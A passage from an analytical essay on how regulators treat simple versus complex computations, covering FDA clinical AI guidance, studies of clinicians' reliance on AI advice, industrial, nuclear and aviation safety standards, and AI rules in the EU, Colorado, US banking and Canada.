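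Others think the new guidance is too lax. The FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They want research on how much information to give doctors, and when, because too much can hide the important details. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) doubts that busy physicians will click through layers of explanation when the answer looks reasonable.

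### Whether seeing the formula helps

The legal test is whether the software is "intended for the purpose of enabling" review, not whether clinicians actually review anything. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* similarly criticizes European device law for using the maker's stated purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, although the software's influence depends on how people behave. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test how people use their software. But when asked at the town hall what kind of test would show that clinicians can review the software independently, Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations.

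*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on a related question, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's formula or only its predictions. They also varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. For nearly every apartment, the two versions' predictions were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented to them.

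People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at working out what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. But neither formula led people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better on average by accepting its price unchanged.

The researchers then tested whether people would catch a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who had seen the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who had not. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed the procedure:

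| Experiment | People | Procedure | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the national level | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

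One possible explanation is that people who can predict the model's price become anchored to it. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own. The fourth experiment left out that step, but the formula still made people worse at correcting the mistake when they got no warning. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment.

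The participants were not experts, and the experiments tested only one kind of task, so doctors might do better. Still, the exemption treats predicting a model and noticing its mistakes as one ability, and in these experiments the people who could best predict the model were no better at noticing when it was wrong. In three of the four experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at noticing mistakes.

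The researchers, however, could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment would expose the fault. Understanding the formula helped people looking for failures in advance much more than it helped people working through a series of cases. That is a reason to have somebody inspect understandable software, but the exemption removes the FDA's inspection.

The FDA's guidance recommends that software point out unexpected input, which is similar to the warning in the fourth experiment. It does not recommend that clinicians record their own opinion first, although doing so also removed the harm.

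### Clinicians who get wrong advice

Studies of clinicians show that professional knowledge only partly protects them from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. These figures may not carry over to hospitals, because no real AI made the suggestions and 12 errors in 40 cases is an unusually high rate.

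These radiologists received a suggested category and no reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether reasons help. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions:

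| Advice | GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

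The last column covers only cases where GPT-4's first answer was wrong. Where it has two figures, the lower is for cases where the explanation was still correct, and the higher is for cases where the explanation was also wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, which supports the idea behind the fourth criterion, but the advice that included it was also right more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally accurate, the reasoning made no significant difference. It still helped in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in about three cases out of ten, though some might have made the same mistake alone.

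The ranked list did worst. Doctors are used to this format, and the FDA gives it as an example of output that meets the third criterion, although the program in the study would not be exempt because it analyses medical images. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so the high rate of agreement with wrong answers rests on few cases and needs confirmation. Still, doctors may in practice treat a list of options as a recommendation to choose the first one.

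*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study of doctors who received AI suggestions during a consultation, also reports a sign of overreliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. The review adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. People also defer to AI more when its advice is harder to check. If so, clinicians will review recommendations least thoroughly when review would be most valuable.

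Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. As AI improves, doctors who review its recommendations may therefore reject some correct ones while still accepting some wrong ones.

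### Testing instead of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not insist on understanding. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin and lithium because they could observe the effects, although aspirin was used for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it works, and the way lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain after decades of use. London also warned that theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be worse evidence than a careful test. He concluded that regulators should ask whether an AI system is reliable for a particular use, and that preferring a less accurate system because people can interpret it may harm patients.

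A trial of heart drugs supports his warning. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death. Any doctor could easily have reviewed this reasoning, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo around 1990, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often.

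The best reply to London is to accept all this but point out that AI systems rarely go through tests like those for drugs. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Of these, 24 percent had no clinical performance study, and only 2 percent of the studies that were done were randomized trials. Testing a model's accuracy on old records also doesn't show what happens when doctors use it. The pneumonia model that Lipton described had learned the rule "asthma lowers the risk." An accuracy test on similar records would not have revealed the danger of using that model to decide whom to treat first, but a doctor who read the rule would at least have questioned it.

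London could answer that this calls for a better test, in which some hospitals use the model to set priorities and others do not. That seems right, and such a trial would be more convincing than a doctor's suspicion. But trials take time, and software, unlike a drug, can change after its trial. A hospital's program may rely on a language model that another company can update at any time. Until someone repeats the trial, a doctor who understands the recommendation may be the only protection against a fault in the new version.

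Neither side of this argument supports an exemption from outside checks. London would replace understanding with rigorous tests, and someone has to judge whether the tests were good enough. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their validation studies, but leaves each clinician to assess them.

For generative AI that does count as a device, the FDA is considering an approach closer to London's. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach, inspired by how medicine examines and licenses doctors. The finished product would first go through benchmark tests, and clinical studies would then confirm how it performs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA would assess risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be, not by how well anyone understands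 the software. These are only ideas for discussion, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that they are neither guidance nor a change of policy.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained which generative AI functions count as devices. A language model that met the four criteria would not have to take the competency tests, even if it would do poorly on them. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The exemption, however, depends on clinicians being able to evaluate a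 tool's recommendations themselves.

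## Safety-critical parts simple enough to test completely

The FDA's exemption depends on what a clinician could review. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft also treat simple devices more leniently, but they judge simplicity by things an outsider can check, such as test results, failure records and the number of states in a design.

### Type A and Type B parts

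Suppose a chemical plant must close a valve whenever the pressure in a tank gets too high. This takes a pressure sensor, the valve and some logic to connect them. Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recounts in *Functional Safety* (2026) that when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted they were fit for safety work. Relays were easier to understand and verify, while a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular condition triggered it. Industry adopted software anyway, because it can report its own faults and control plants too large for relays. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, sets requirements for such systems.

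The standard classes a part as Type A if the ways its components can fail are well defined, engineers can completely determine how it behaves when it has a fault, and there is enough dependable failure data from real use. Any other part is Type B. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1999), one Type B component makes the whole subsystem Type B. Under Lundteigen's rules of thumb, switches and valves without programmed logic are Type A. Controllers are usually Type B because they and their software are too complex for anyone to be certain of knowing every way they might fail.

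Type A parts are not exempt from the standard, but they can often do the same job with less redundancy. The amount depends first on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how much risk the safety function has to remove. At SIL 2, a function that is rarely needed must fail in fewer than one in 100 of the cases where it is needed. The amount of redundancy also depends on the safe failure fraction:

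safe failure fraction = (safe failures + dangerous failures that the device detects) / all failures

In the chemical plant, a safe failure closes the valve for no reason, and a dangerous one leaves it open when the pressure rises. The table gives the highest level that the standard allows, where "two devices" means that either can do the job alone:

| Safe failure fraction | One device, Type A | One device, Type B | Two devices, Type A | Two devices, Type B |
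|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | Not allowed | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

In one of Lundteigen's examples, a plant needs a pressure sensor for a SIL 2 function, and a single Type A sensor with a safe failure fraction of 75 percent is enough. If the same sensor were Type B, the function would need two, or one that detected enough of its own faults to reach 90 percent. Above 99 percent, the requirements are the same for both types, so a device can make up for being poorly understood by detecting nearly all its dangerous faults.

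Most other requirements still apply to both types. Engineers still have to calculate how often the whole safety function will fail, and the operator has to plan the work, arrange independent reviews, record failures and train staff. Lundteigen compares the redundancy rules to brake pads because they limit how far a designer can rely on the calculated failure rate, which may rest on optimistic data.

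One clause of the standard also comes close to the understanding threshold. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, lets developers skip certain requirements for "low complexity" systems with dependable field experience if they justify doing so. The 2010 edition remains in force. Voting on the IEC's revised hardware requirements (2026) closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The IEC's 2025 draft of those requirements still has separate tables for the two types.

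### Two weak points in the industrial rules

A device's safe failure fraction can rise without the device becoming any safer. Suppose a Type B device has 10 undetected dangerous failures and 10 safe ones over some period. Its fraction is 50 percent, so the plant can't use it alone. If a redesign adds 80 needless shutdowns and changes nothing else, the fraction rises to 90 percent and the rules allow the device to serve alone at SIL 2, although it fails dangerously just as often. Lundteigen notes that safe failures count only if they bring the plant to its safe state, so faults that have no effect can't raise the fraction, but extra shutdowns still can. The separate calculation of the failure rate limits this problem, since a device that fails dangerously too often will not meet the target however high its fraction is.

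The standard also offers a route based on a long operating record, regardless of the type and the fraction. Under this route, a rarely needed SIL 2 function requires only one device of each kind. There is no agreed minimum for the record, but Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least 10 applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a Type B sensor with a fraction of 85 percent needs a second sensor under the usual rules but not under this route. However, the designer has to use more cautious failure rates and may need to add the second sensor anyway. The route resembles London's argument that doctors can rely on a drug whose mechanism they don't know. Its main weakness with software is that an update can make the operating record worthless.

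### Every combination of inputs

A second sensor protects against random failures, but not against a design fault that both sensors share. This is a serious concern in nuclear power plants, where several redundant channels can each shut down the reactor. If all of them run the same program, one hidden fault may disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants to analyse such failures in digital systems. If a failure poses a significant risk and nothing else adequately prevents or limits it, the plant needs a backup that works differently.

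The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, lets an applicant drop a possible common-cause failure from further analysis if tests have ruled out hidden design defects. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between states. For continuous inputs such as temperature, they must cover the whole operating range and specified readings above and below it. Testers must compare all the outputs with answers set beforehand, and the system they test must accurately represent the one the plant will install.

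The number of cases doubles with every additional binary input:

| Device | Cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 binary inputs, no memory | 65,536 | Under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 32 binary inputs, no memory | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 binary inputs, no memory | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 16 binary inputs and 48 bits of memory | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |

Adding machines helps only a little. A thousand of them would cut the testing time from 585 years to seven months, but ten more inputs would bring it back to about 600 years. Java's faulty midpoint line has 64 bits of input, 32 each for "low" and "high". Testing only the pairs that can occur in a search, where 0 ≤ low ≤ high, would still take one machine about 73 years. Someone who suspected the fault could expose it with a single pair.

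Memory makes a device harder to test because the same input can have different effects at different times. In the last row of the table, six bytes of memory are enough to make a 16-input device as hard to test as a 64-input one, if every pattern in memory can occur. Testing every sequence of inputs separately would be even harder, because sequences can be of any length and just four successive inputs to a 16-input device make 65,536⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, sequences. But if the device has only eight internal states, testers can try each input in each state and check both the output and the next state. That takes 8 × 65,536, or 524,288, tests and covers sequences of every length, because each step depends only on the current state and input. Devices this small avoid the undecidability that makes programs with unlimited memory hard to predict.

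Testers can only do this if they know that there are eight states. A device with a hidden counter might work perfectly for a million steps and then fail, and no quick test from the outside would reveal the counter. Testers also need to know what the inputs are. The payroll program that starts to divert a cent from every wage in 2030 takes the date as an input, so a test that never changed the date would be incomplete. Complete testing therefore requires engineers to know the design's states and inputs, but not why it works.

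The NRC states in its guidance that digital control systems generally "cannot be fully tested", apart from a few with relatively simple designs. Applicants have options other than full testing, such as building redundant channels in different ways so that they are unlikely to share a fault.

Passing the tests exempts the applicant from only one kind of analysis. The applicant must still describe how the plant as a whole is protected and address random failures under separate guidance. The main control room normally also needs displays and manual controls that don't depend on the digital system, unless the applicant shows that another arrangement is as safe.

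The NRC expects more analysis of systems whose failure would be more serious. A system that shuts down the reactor always needs a detailed assessment, although complete testing can be part of it. A chiller that cools the control room can get a less rigorous assessment, since staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary. For the least important systems, the applicant can skip the detailed assessment by showing that a failure would do no serious harm and that the system is not connected to a more important one. Since a 2023 policy change, applicants can also argue that a particular common-cause failure adds too little risk to matter. A system too complicated to test completely may therefore need no further analysis if its failure would be tolerable.

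### Simple chips in aircraft

Aircraft makers design or configure custom chips for particular jobs. The industry standard for these chips, DO-254 (2000), separates simple devices from complex ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply the standard. A chip counts as simple only if its design allows tests and analyses to show that it will work correctly in all foreseeable conditions. The European regulator EASA uses the same criterion in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

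The FAA lists features to consider when deciding whether a chip is "simple", including how many functions, clocks and internal states it has and how independent the functions are. It sets no numerical limits, and manufacturers may propose their own criteria. They must justify a "simple" rating in the plan they submit for certification.

Classifying a chip as simple mainly reduces paperwork. The manufacturer can document much less of the design process, but must still define the chip's functions, verify all of them, control versions, report problems and check that the finished chip matches the design. It must also confirm that the timing holds across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing. A complex chip needs a fuller record of the design process, because tests and analyses of the finished chip aren't enough to establish that it works correctly.

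The FAA's guidance again treats the severity of a failure separately from the simplicity of the part. Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level based on how serious its failure could be, starting at A for catastrophic failures. The guidance covers levels A to C, with fewer requirements at C, and manufacturers don't have to follow it at level D. A complex chip at level D can therefore have fewer requirements to meet under this guidance than a simple chip at level A.

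The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) explains that, under the original definition in DO-254, a manufacturer could in theory verify a complex chip exhaustively with formal analysis and then classify it as simple. The FAA now treats such a chip as complex however it was verified, because it classifies chips by their design. This is cautious, since a formal analysis can miss a gap in the specification that engineers may be more likely to notice in a small design. But it also means that two chips with equally complete evidence can be subject to different requirements, so the FAA has kept part of the idea that simplicity itself deserves lenient treatment.

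The FAA's examples of ready-made processors suggest what it means by simplicity. It classes one processor as simple, even though it has several functional parts, because those parts exchange data with the central core and not with each other. It classes another as complex because its parts also interact with each other and engineers can reconfigure the paths between them. The FAA warns that a device built entirely from simple items may itself be complex, just as the two booksellers' pricing rules were complex in combination. These ratings apply to the processor and not to the software it runs, so a processor that the FAA would call simple could run Antihydra's rule until it ran out of memory.

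### Evidence in place of understanding

These criteria do fairly well on the four tests for a workable threshold. Officials can apply them before a device goes into use, and all three sets of rules tie the decision to a particular version or operating record. They also address risk directly by basing duties on what a failure would do as well as how simple the device is. To qualify, a manufacturer has to produce test results, a justified analysis or field data, and can't just declare that a competent engineer would understand the design.

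Agreement between assessors is less certain. NRC reviewers can count the input combinations and check whether the applicant tested them all, but engineers might disagree about whether failure data are "sufficient" for Type A, or whether a chip with 30 internal states is simple. Lundteigen calls the sorting into types "relatively pragmatic", and the FAA expects manufacturers to document their reasons when a ready-made device is borderline.

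Very little software is simple enough to test completely. The payroll formula is, if its inputs are limited. If hours run from 0 to 168 in quarter-hour steps and hourly rates run from one cent to $100, there are 673 × 10,000, or about 6.7 million, cases, which a laptop could test quickly. Somebody would still need an independent source of correct answers, because a wrong overtime rule would pass every test if the expected answers came from the formula itself. A program with ten inputs, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ cases, which would take over 3,000 years to test at a billion tests a second. At the same rate, testing a language model on every five-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take about 10 million years, and nobody has a list of the right replies.

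## How laws sort computations into tiers

Engineers who give a simple chip lighter treatment also consider how much harm its failure would do. Lawmakers who write rules for AI and automated decisions have to weigh both simplicity and harm, but they don't all do so in the same order. The European Union first considers the kind of computation. Colorado starts with the decision the computation affects, then exempts some simple tools. American bank regulators exclude the simplest computations and also the newest ones, while Canada's government sorts computations by impact and gives simplicity very little weight.

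### What the EU counts as AI

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems and models, so a computation that doesn't count as AI escapes it altogether. Recital 12, part of the preamble that explains the Act, describes the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The payroll formula is a clear example. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add four groups of systems that fall outside, or may do so:

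| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing | An ordinary spreadsheet, or a search for last month's customers |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by fixed rules |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average |
| Aids to mathematical optimization | Machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation |

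These exclusions often depend on where a system's rules came from, and never on whether anyone understands the system. For example, the loan model approves anyone for whom 5A + 3B + 2C + D is at least 6. If a loan officer chose those points herself, the model is outside the Act because people defined all its rules. If a program worked out the same points from past repayments, the model learned from data and may well be covered by the Act, even though it uses the same formula, makes the same decisions about the same applicants, and takes the same effort to understand.

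This distinction has some merit, because nobody chose the fitted points and so people may not have noticed what they reflect, as happened with the pneumonia model that learned to rate asthma patients as lower risk. But a loan officer can also build a prejudice into points she picks by hand, and being refused by a human-made rule is no better for the applicant.

The boundary is also unclear. Early medical diagnosis programs, which applied rules supplied by doctors, count as AI under the guidelines because they draw conclusions by logical inference. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet they exclude the chess program, which works by search. Such a program could play better than any human and still fall outside the definition. The European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court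 of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Age and performance as grounds for exclusion

Two of the grounds in the guidelines are odd for a law about risk. One is that many years of established use could, the guidelines suggest, indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Long use gives people time to discover how a method fails, but a method's age is weak evidence about a particular program that uses it. Java's faulty search routine used one of the oldest procedures in computing. The industrial safety standard that gives credit for experience requires failure records from the device itself. A lender's new model cannot have such records, however old its statistical method is.

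The other ground for exclusion is performance. The guidelines exclude any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this would exempt an elaborate neural network that predicts no better than an average, so a developer could avoid the Act by building a bad model. The Commission is unlikely to intend that, since its examples are all simple baselines. But a simple baseline can do a lot of harm when somebody acts on it, as with Robodebt, which relied on an average just as the temperature forecast does.

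These grounds matter most for logistic regression, the method behind many credit scores. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". A lender could read this as excluding logistic regression itself. A consumer group could reply that the paragraph concerns tools that make calculations faster, and that a credit model fitted to past loans is ordinary supervised learning, which the guidelines elsewhere treat as AI. The second reading seems to fit the examples better, since they involve speeding up simulations and sharing out satellite bandwidth. The answer matters because the Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

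The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions and high-risk rules apply only to particular uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. But a system's use matters only if the system first meets the Act's definition of an AI system, so a harmful system that falls outside the definition is exempt whatever its use.

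The EU amended the Act in 2026 but does not appear to have changed this definition. According to the European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only gained time.

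### Colorado's wide definition and its spreadsheet exemption

Colorado starts with a much wider definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, concerns any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output for a decision about an individual. This includes technology that learned nothing from data. But the law's duties apply only when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

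From 1 January 2027, an organization that uses such a tool must tell people that it does. If the decision goes against someone, the organization must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained human who can overturn the result. The new act is less strict than the 2024 law it replaces, which never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it drops impact assessments, risk-management programs and the duty of reasonable care.

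The act excludes calculators unconditionally, without defining the word. It also excludes spreadsheets if they "require human analysis" and use no machine learning or language models. The 2024 law exempted both unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003*, 2024). The exemption for spreadsheets now depends on the technique used and on human involvement, rather than on the tool's role in consequential decisions.

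Suppose a landlord's spreadsheet divides each applicant's income by the rent and sorts the results, and the landlord offers the flat to the top applicant. The landlord will say that the list requires human analysis because somebody has to read it. An applicant could answer that picking the first name is not analysis. The applicant has the better argument, but if the landlord wins, a wrong cell reference could deny people a home, and nobody would have to tell them that a spreadsheet was involved. Human analysis is a weak safeguard against such errors anyway, as the spreadsheet inspections showed.

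### The dispute over if-then rules

Colorado's draft regulations cover some computations even simpler than the landlord's. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, give the example of a program that helps people on low and middle incomes with the costs of buying a home. Its system turns an applicant down because her income is above the $75,000 limit. The whole computation is one comparison, which anybody can understand, but the draft still covers it. Even though an employee reviews the result, the organization has to send the applicant an explanation.

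Under the same draft, an organization must be able to explain how the tool influenced the decision, or it does not comply. Being able to explain a tool earns no exemption, because the organization owes that explanation to the people it turns down.

Business groups want if-then rules exempted from oversight. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that tools applying fixed human criteria should not be covered at all, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". The $75,000 limit fits that description and can be explained in one sentence. Robodebt also had no discretion, and that was much of the problem with it.

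Crenshaw makes a stronger objection to another part of the October draft. It presumes that a tool influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose that the tool and the reviewer each get 90 percent of yes-or-no cases right, and neither influences the other. They will still agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

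0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 percent of cases. The presumption would then be wrong every time it applied. However, an outsider looking at the decisions can't easily tell an independent reviewer from one who clicks "agree", and the organization is in the best position to show which it has. By Crenshaw's own account, it can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial information independently, or that it consistently applied a hard cut-off. Final rules are due by the start of 2027.

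California relies even more on the reviewer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the state's new rules apply only where a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender could therefore exempt a language model that nobody understands from these rules by adding a qualified reviewer. The experiment in which experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions gives reason to doubt that such a reviewer is a sufficient safeguard.

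### Bank models, and what the guidance leaves out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) advises banks on how to control the statistical models they use to set prices, estimate losses and decide whom to lend to. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011.

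SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". It also excludes rule-based software, as long as no such theory underlies its design or use. That condition is sensible because it depends on the theory behind a tool rather than its file format. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk spreadsheets would count as a model today because they rested on statistical theory.

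Under the guidance, a bank should judge the importance of each model covered by how much business depends on it and what it is for, and scrutinize the important ones more thoroughly. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it and watch for changes. Complexity adds to a model's inherent risk, but the guidance warns that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if misused. Banks should also consider how models interact. Independent experts should challenge a model's assumptions, and where its theory is hard to assess, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

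A footnote then leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is the reverse of the understanding threshold. The regulators still expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance to decide what controls these tools need, as with the excluded spreadsheets. There may be a practical case for waiting, since much of the guidance is about comparing estimates with what later happened, which does not suit a system that writes letters or moves money. But novelty is normally a reason for more caution. The exclusion also has an odd result when an AI agent consults a credit model and then approves a loan, because the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

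The guidance is not enforceable, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Four computations under three sets of rules

This table compares how all three treat the same four computations. A contractor runs the benefit-averaging rule for a government agency, and a bank runs the other three computations. The bank's staff chose the points in the spreadsheet themselves.

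| Computation | EU AI Act | Colorado | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that averages a year's pay to assess benefits | Probably outside, because people wrote the whole rule | Probably covered | Outside, since it is not a bank's model (and a bank's version would be plain arithmetic) |
| Spreadsheet that adds up points for loan applicants | Probably outside | Exempt if it requires human analysis; probably covered if the score alone decides | Probably outside, unless statistical or financial theory lies behind the points |
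| Logistic regression that predicts who will repay | Unclear; high-risk if it counts as AI | Covered if it materially influences the decision | Covered |
| Language-model agent that approves loans | Covered, high-risk | Covered | Outside, but the bank should set its own controls |

Only Colorado's law is likely to cover the averaging rule, which resembles the most harmful computation described so far. The bank guidance doesn't cover the agent, which is the hardest of the four computations to understand. The spreadsheet may be exempt in all three columns, but no other computation has the same result in all three.

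The disagreement arises partly because the rules bind different parties. The AI Act binds the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them, public or private, including some outside the EU whose systems produce results that people use there. Colorado's act binds developers and users "doing business in Colorado", which, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, includes nonprofits and firms of any size. That phrase describes a contractor better than a government department, so the act might not cover a state agency that ran the averaging rule itself. The Federal Reserve addresses its guidance to banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets.

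Exemptions from different laws can also combine. Colorado's act excludes medical devices that the FDA oversees, presumably to avoid regulating them twice. That exclusion doesn't cover software that is exempt from FDA oversight because a clinician can review its basis. But the act separately exempts most health care providers, so a hospital's software could be exempt from both the FDA's checks and most of Colorado's.

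### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers technology that helps or replaces the judgment of officials who make administrative decisions. Its definition names rule-based systems and regression alongside machine learning, so an averaging rule used in these decisions would be covered, however simple it is. The directive binds federal departments, with exceptions such as national security systems, and does not apply to private banks or landlords.

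Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. Most questions add points for risk. They ask about the people affected, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and what data the system uses. One asks whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain. The department's share of the possible points determines the level:

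| Share of risk points | Level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | I |
| 26 to 50% | II |
| 51 to 75% | III |
| 76 to 100% | IV |

Higher levels bring more duties. Outside experts have to review the system at Level II and above, and a human has to make the final decision at Level III and above. The other questions are about precautions, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions may take 15 percent off its risk score.

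The exact points have changed over time, so suppose that the risk questions carry 170 points in all and that a system which is hard to explain gets 3 of them. Say that the averaging rule scores 96. A neural network that did the same job, and differed only in being hard to explain, would score 99:

| | Risk points | Share of 170 | Level | Share after 15% off | Level after 15% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
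| Averaging rule | 96 | 56% | III | 48% | II |
| Neural network | 99 | 58% | III | 50% | II |

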